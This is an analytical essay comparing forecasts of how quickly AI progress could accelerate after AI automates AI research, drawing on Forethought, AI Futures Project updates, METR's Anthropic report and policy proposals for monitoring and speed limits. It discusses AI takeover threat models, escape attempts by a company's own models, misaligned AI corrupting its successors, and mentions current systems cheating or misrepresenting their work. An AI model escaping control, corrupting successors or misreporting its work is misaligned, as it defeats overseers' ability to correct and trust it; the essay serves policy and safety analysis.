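Some of the simulated takeoffs go from SAR to ASI in months. In others, the explosion stops short of ASI, and AI gets there only when the company gets more compute. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to ASI in less than a year, and a 43% chance in less than three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his overall forecast, which puts his median between one and three years, compared with more than three in the model.

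Lifland made the adjustment because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These respond more slowly than software, but he thought a year might be enough for them to matter. A company with abundant AI labour could also move into research that needs fewer experiments. He thought takeoff would, on balance, be slower than the model predicts because of unknown mistakes in it, but gave this less weight. Kokotajlo called the model the best available but trusted it less for the speed of takeoff than for when takeoff starts.

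These odds look lower than Forethought's chance of about 60% that three years of progress fit into one, but Lifland's interval starts sooner, when people still choose the experiments, and probably ends later. Forethought uses an estimate by Greenblatt to suggest that AI researchers that started at the level of top experts would, after six OOMs of progress, exceed them by three times the gap between a top and a median expert. If ability rises evenly, each such gap takes roughly two OOMs, so a Superintelligent AI Researcher, which is two gaps above the best human, would come roughly four OOMs after AI reaches the best human's level.

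If ASARA already matches the best researchers, as Forethought assumes in that passage, the four OOMs take about ten months in the run with median values. If ASARA is only as good as a median researcher, it needs two more OOMs, and all six take 26 months. Nobody has tested Greenblatt's estimate, so these figures support only the conclusion that ASI is probably a more distant end point than three years' worth of AI progress. If so, Lifland and Forethought disagree less than their percentages suggest.

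### What changed in November 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed little except their methods in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They began to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, which they preferred to extrapolating METR's task lengths because nobody knows how long the tasks an Automated Coder can do should be.

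On 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect SAR to arrive in 2027, unless someone substantially and deliberately slows AI development. They also give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

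METR's figures imply that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, since AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. According to Lifland and colleagues, this speed-up puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

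| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

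The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's report influenced several of them and most of the others use Anthropic's own figures. Staff may also overestimate their productivity, in which case mid-2028 is too early. But the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research.

February 2027 is the least secure of these dates. The model's inputs had made a speed-up of 1.7 very unlikely, so the method keeps only a small and unusual share of the runs. In the median remaining run, AI's research taste had matched a median researcher's by September 2026, when people at Anthropic were still in charge of the research. If the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date of SAR moves later. Lifland and colleagues examined why their model had been wrong and came to no firm conclusion. They published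 quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main result.

All these results are dates, but together they imply something about the interval. TED-AI would be able to do AI research as well as anyone, so it should not arrive before SAR. If "likely" means a 70% chance of SAR by the end of 2027, and TED-AI has a 50% chance by then (the middle of its range), TED-AI would arrive by the end of 2027 in five of every seven cases in which SAR does. On these forecasts, the step from automated research to AI that can do all white-collar work would therefore probably take months rather than years, at least if SAR comes in 2027. This is close to the pace in AI 2027 and faster than Lifland's December 2025 odds suggest.

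The authors also use Tom Davidson's toy model, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. This implies SAR in 2027. Davidson is more doubtful of that condition than the authors seem to be. Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* on 18 November that METR's findings had moved his forecast of when AI will fully automate research much earlier, but had only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress will accelerate afterwards.

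He now thinks better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed, because Anthropic's research labour grew a great deal while its index score rose by only about two years' worth of progress. He is less sure that the extra labour can make up for scarce compute. A doubling of the pace is evidence against the extreme view that more labour barely helps, but it can't rule out that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. He thinks an explosion "could still go either way".

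Davidson points out that people who doubt the value of AI labour still have to explain the faster progress. If AI did not cause it, and neither hiring nor growth in compute for experiments sped up, then each unit of research effort must be producing more progress than before, which also makes an explosion more likely.

It isn't clear that other companies have sped up as much. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that in real work at OpenAI and Google, AI completes far shorter tasks than the AI Futures forecasts imply. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.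 He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

### Months from now and months from automation

The shortest timeline from November is Lifland's, who wrote after METR's report that he was very worried that humanity might no longer control its future "within 3-12 months". thezvi quotes the statement in full, together with Lifland's new median of 2027 for SAR, down from about 2030. The period runs from November 2026 to some time between February and November 2027. It doesn't measure Forethought's window, because it has to include the rest of the work needed to automate AI research.

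If SAR arrived in July 2027, for instance, only the last four of the twelve months would come after full automation. The lower figure of three months would run out in February 2027, the earliest date any of the group's methods gives for SAR, and would leave no time after it. The statement also expresses a worry about what might happen, so it isn't Lifland's median forecast. The end point is also unclear. In the replies that thezvi collects, an OpenAI employee complains that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

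Paul Christiano sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months of November 2026, or by May 2027, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. That November he also gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and three talks, which Zvi Mowshowitz identifies in *AI #196* as the Hinton lectures. In Mowshowitz's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks very rapid progress is close and AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he calls for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

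The end point is a catastrophe, which might need much less than superintelligence or come well after it. "A reasonable chance" could also mean anything from a few per cent to nearly half. So these figures can't confirm or contradict a seven-month window after ASARA. They do show how far opinion has moved, since the AI Futures Project had listed Christiano's earlier essay *Takeoff speeds* as a leading argument that takeoff would be slow.

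Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, also counting from November 2026. She has called for far more and better evidence. Mother Jones describes a forecast of a government overthrow by May as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

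### What AI researchers expect

Most of these forecasters know one another's work well and write about AI risk for a living. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) covers a somewhat wider range of opinion. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

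Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what that would look like and how it would unfold. They then asked how companies would deploy such systems, and ended with questions about risks, regulation and "red lines" that should trigger a strong response.

The researchers largely agreed on the route, with seventeen describing AI that gets better at coding, then works more independently, and eventually does research itself. One company researcher expected that a model very good at coding would need only a little more work to become superhuman at AI research. On his view, the step from Automated Coder to SAR would be short, whereas it takes up much of the time in AI 2027.

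All but two of the researchers were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating research, but they disagreed widely about when it would come and how fast it would go. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. This could be because people inside the companies see better evidence, or because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to take jobs there.

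Field and colleagues also defined ASARA much more weakly than Forethought does, telling participants that it means AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. ASARA arguably exists already by that definition, so an answer about the time after ASARA could refer to a period that began before full automation.

The sample is small and probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. The interviewers invited 182 researchers, and 14% agreed. They found some by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts or other participants. Claude sorted the participants' positions into categories for some of the results. The study is better evidence of which disagreements exist than of how many AI researchers hold each view.

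One of its findings bears on the assumption of fixed compute. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep research-capable AI internal, four expected a public release and six gave mixed answers. In ten of the interviews, participants pointed out that chips serving customers can't do research at the same time. A company could therefore increase its research compute after ASARA arrives by serving fewer customers, without buying more chips, and this would shorten the window. Participants in ten interviews also stressed that companies need revenue and investors, which limits how much compute a company could shift to research.

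### The forecasts side by side

In the table, only the rows for ASARA, human-level AI and human professionals start at roughly the same point. The last four rows count from November 2026, so they include time before full automation.

| Forecast | Start | End | Interval | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Intelligence explosion begins | Explosion ends | Seconds to years | Lessons from evolution, chess and economics apply to AI |
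| Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Uncertain, with days or weeks plausible | Human-level AI can quickly improve itself |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them | About 3 years (median) | Chips and spending keep growing |
| Davidson, 2023 | Level of a human professional | Far above that level | Less than a year | A guess outside the main model |
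| AI 2027 scenario, 2025 | AI passes human level | Superintelligence | About 6–9 months | AI greatly speeds up work that would take people many years |
| Forethought, 2025 | ASARA deployed | 3 more years' worth of AI progress | 7 months with median inputs | Fixed chips and no pauses |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | ASI | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years | Research taste drives progress |
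| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | November 2026 | SAR | Likely within 14 months | METR is right and nobody slows down |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% within 14 months | METR is right and nobody slows down |
| Lifland, November 2026 | November 2026 | Humans lose control | 3–12 months, as a worry | METR is right and nobody slows down |
| Christiano, November 2026 | November 2026 | Mass deaths, overthrow of the government or AI takeover | 6–12 months, as a possibility | Very rapid progress without a pause |

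## What the estimates imply for the time left

With Forethought's median inputs, a company that has fully automated its research needs about seven months to make three years' worth of AI progress on its existing chips. The time left depends on how much progress would be dangerous. It is less than three months if one more year's worth is enough, and more than two years if the danger only begins after six years' worth.

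The table applies Forethought's formula to three values of r, the returns to software research. Each column assumes an initial speed-up of 8, a p of 0.3 and a limit 11 years' worth of progress away. Forethought did not publish these times, which are calculated here from its formula.

| AI progress after ASARA | Fizzle (r = 0.6) | Median case (r = 1.2) | Strong explosion (r = 2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
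| 1 year's worth | 5 months | 2.7 months | 2.0 months |
| 3 years' worth | 12 years | 7.3 months | 3.2 months |
| 6 years' worth | Effectively never | 26 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 years' worth | Effectively never | Effectively never | 5.6 months |

"Effectively never" means tens of thousands of years or more, on fixed chips.

For one year's worth of progress, the three cases are only three months apart, so someone concerned with that first year doesn't need to know whether progress will accelerate. The initial speed-up matters more, because halving it doubles every time in the table. For three years' worth, r matters far more than anything else. Two people can accept the same estimates and still disagree about how urgent the problem is if one fears AI slightly better than ASARA and the other fears AI that could outwit whole governments.

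### How the time is spread

In the strong explosion, the first year's worth of software progress takes 62 days and the second takes 25. The next four take about 11, 5, 3 and 2 days. Halfway through the 3.6 months, less than one of the six years' worth of progress has happened. In the fizzle, progress slows, and the first year's worth takes five months, the second 21 months and the third ten years. In the median case, each of the first three years' worth takes between two and three months.

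Waiting for clear signs of an explosion is risky because the scenarios would be very hard to tell apart in the first month. Software doubles about 2.4 times that month in the fizzle, 2.7 times in the median case and 3.0 times in the strong explosion. Even with about a year of data on Anthropic's acceleration, METR's confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

Suppose a regulator plans to act once software is improving twice as fast as it was on the day the company deployed ASARA. In the strong explosion, software reaches that pace after about seven weeks, and six years' worth of progress is complete eight weeks later. If the regulator then needed two months to agree on a response, all of that progress would be complete before it acted.

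Progress in the last days of this scenario is unrealistically fast, because a company has to train and test each new system. If training and testing stretched the final three years' worth of progress from ten days to a few months, the same regulator would have time to act, so long training runs would be useful even if they didn't prevent the explosion.

Waiting for a clear trend is also a mistake in a fizzle, because progress is fastest at the beginning. By the time the slowdown is clear, the first year's progress will already have happened. Safeguards against AI at the level reached that year would have to be ready when the company deploys ASARA, whatever r turns out to be.

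### What three or six years of progress might amount to

In Forethought's comparison, three years of progress took OpenAI from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and three more took it to o3, which could work through difficult competition problems in mathematics and programming. Forethought expects another step of that size to take AI from matching top experts in AI research to being significantly superhuman in many broad domains.

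The comparison gives a sense of scale, but during the earlier steps people could give AI examples of good work. Chan and colleagues point out that people may struggle to do this for superhuman systems. In mathematics and coding, models can already learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the results quickly. In biology, they might have to wait for slower and more expensive experiments. Three years' worth of progress could therefore take AI much further in some fields than in others.

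Ryan Greenblatt gives a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. He guesses that a company that has just automated its research could run 20,000 copies of an AI, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and thinking 50 times as fast. For every tenfold rise in effective compute, he expects three times as many copies, 25% faster thinking and an improvement in ability of about 1.2 standard deviations. (One standard deviation above the median puts a person ahead of 84% of their profession.)

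After a millionfold rise, the company would have 20 million copies that think 200 times as fast as people. Together they would do as much work as four billion people. Each would also be about six standard deviations better than the best human. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median, so these AIs would surpass the best human by more than the best human surpasses an ordinary professional.

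A thousandfold rise, which Forethought counts as three years of progress, would give roughly 540,000 copies thinking 100 times as fast. They would be about three standard deviations better than the best human researchers. Greenblatt estimates that this lead is about as large as the gap between a median employee at an AI company and its few best researchers.

Greenblatt describes the post as more speculative and confusing than his usual work. He bases his figure of 1.2 standard deviations of ability per tenfold rise in effective compute partly on exams, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Comparisons with human brain size give two to six standard deviations, so his figure could be much too low. But most of the evidence comes from within the human range, and he warns that in some fields greater ability may stop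 helping soon after AI passes the best people. A single figure also leaves out differences within a job, since an AI can be far better than any expert at one part and merely competent at another.

Greenblatt thinks there is about a 50% chance that the 20 million copies could, within a year, transform technology as much as an advanced ability to build things atom by atom would. On how soon the copies would exist, his median estimate is a millionfold rise in the first year after full automation, if the company goes as fast as it can. He counts a normal year as a 15-fold rise, so this is about five years' worth of progress. Forethought's median inputs give 4.4 years' worth in the first year. The two figures are close, but they aren't entirely independent because Greenblatt gave Forethought feedback on its report.

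### A start that is hard to date

All these times start on the day a company deploys ASARA, but even the company may not be able to identify that day. Eth and Davidson expect AI to automate most research tasks before it automates all of them, and people would meanwhile work on whatever AI still can't do. Greenblatt counts research as fully automated when removing all but five or ten of a company's human researchers would slow progress by less than 5%, after a short time to adjust. That definition is clear, but companies are unlikely to remove that many researchers to test whether they meet it.

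People outside the company have less information. For Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, a journalist asked researchers in 2025 whether companies were hiding far more advanced systems. Most thought the best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones, because a company's valuation depends on showing investors its best work. That gap was reassuring when a release brought a modest improvement, but after full automation a delay of the same length would conceal much more progress. If the public learned of ASARA three months after its deployment, software would already have made about one year's worth of progress in the median case and more than two years' worth in the strong explosion.

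Companies might also have less incentive to release their models. A company that can use its best model to gain a large research lead has a reason to keep the model and its chips for itself, whatever investors want. Chan and colleagues note that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover a company's use of AI for its own research or don't specify what the company must report.

One advantage of a gradual start is that people can measure automation before it is complete. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures. These give warning of ASARA's arrival, but they are much less useful for predicting what will happen afterwards, because the same record of partial automation could be followed by an r above or below 1 after full automation.

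### Safeguards before automation

Eth and Davidson conclude that companies and governments should put safeguards in place before AI automates research, because clear signs of an explosion may come too late. They also see a gap in the many existing proposals that regulate AI through hardware, for example by requiring safety tests for any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. When software improves quickly, a model below that threshold can soon be more capable than the models the rule was written for. Regulators would have to follow a company's research and test the systems it uses internally.

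They therefore want companies to measure their software progress continuously and share the results with trusted third parties. Before training or deploying a model, a company would also test how much AI research the model can do unaided. It could compare the test results with records of how much existing tools help its staff.

Eth and Davidson's most specific proposal is a speed limit. Companies would commit not to develop systems that push AI software progress across the field beyond, say, five times its recent pace unless they had certain safeguards. These would include security that can withstand attacks by hostile states and escape attempts by the company's own models, ways to stop a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors, and outside approval for high-stakes decisions. Eth and Davidson also propose more general measures, such as legal protection for whistleblowers.

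Under Forethought's assumptions, the limit of five would apply early, because ASARA speeds up software progress more than fivefold on the first day in two thirds of the draws. If other companies moved at a similar pace, they would have to meet the conditions while people still did part of the research. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's software was already improving at about 2.8 times its earlier pace in October 2026, although one company's speed doesn't show how fast the whole field is moving.

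In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance they would need to stop later. This is consistent with the timing of a strong explosion, in which a way to stop would come too late if developers designed it only after the acceleration became obvious.

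### The September 2026 paper

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues similarly argue to policymakers that an explosion could compress years of progress into months or less, and that once it starts, "the window for action may close". The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Eth and Davidson.

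One estimate is that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. It uses averages of earlier estimates for three areas of AI research, which give a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The calculation leaves out compute, so each doubling of software multiplies its growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. Nine doublings would take 17 months, after which a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

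Unlike Forethought's, this calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out the jump from suddenly having far more researchers. But it also assumes that doubling research labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Forethought's median is 1.23 times. If r stays at about 1.4 and extra labour helps only as much as Forethought expects, a tenfold acceleration takes about six years instead of 18 months. If progress starts with Forethought's eightfold speed-up, it would reach ten times today's pace in about two months. The 18-month estimate is therefore plausible, since it falls between two much more extreme ones, but it depends heavily on both assumptions.

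Chan and colleagues say they ignore possible shortages of compute and data. Their 90% intervals for r extend below 1 in two of the three areas, so the same evidence is consistent with software progress slowing down rather than accelerating.

The argument for preparing early relies less on these estimates than on how slowly institutions respond. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish. AI might speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. In cybersecurity, defence might keep up because software can fix software, although organisations can still be slow to install the fixes. Seven months would therefore be much less adequate for preparing against some risks than against others.

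Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, for instance by requiring standard reports or placing independent auditors inside them. Companies would report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, which would also improve the estimates of r. Chan and colleagues also want governments to write emergency plans, run war games, and prepare ways to limit how much capabilities can increase in a given period and to pause particular research workloads in data centres.

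According to the paper, such powers are also dangerous. A badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favours, and delaying AI also delays medical treatments. These are good reasons to settle the rules before anyone knows which company will be ahead.

### The case for having years

One can accept most of this and still expect to have years to respond. The researchers Forethought interviewed in 2024 thought that compute for experiments would probably hold back even a fully automated company. If it does, r could be well below 1, and progress from software alone would soon slow down. Developers would presumably keep buying chips, though. Davidson estimated that with an r of 0.6 and growing compute, progress would run at about twice the old pace. Six years' worth of progress would then take almost three years, and ten years' worth almost five. That would leave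 time to pass laws and learn from mistakes, but not decades.

Full automation might be a long way off. In Transformer's 2025 article, Ege Erdil said that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own, and that automating AI research would be vastly harder. The first claim now looks wrong, since AI writes most of the code at leading companies, but the second could still be right. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and that current systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. They also accept that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) notes that nobody has yet seen AI improve itself in an autonomous, self-sustaining cycle.

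Even superhuman AI might change the world more slowly than it changes AI research, for reasons Chan and colleagues list, including the time needed to run scientific experiments, build supply chains for special materials and comply with regulations. AI might also become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, and it could speed up safety research. So even if AI made six years' worth of progress in a few months, some of its effects could take years to arrive. Such delays offer less protection against cyberattacks or loss of control, because these don't require new factories.

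These arguments support expecting more time in the later rows of the table than in the first. But even in the fizzle, a year's worth of progress takes only five months. The arguments also matter for which measures to take now. Reporting and monitoring would be a fairly small burden if progress turned out to be slow, whereas a long pause would be a large one. *Quickly, There's No Time*, from the newsletter thezvi, argues that a plan should work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 but also include a fallback in case it takes longer.
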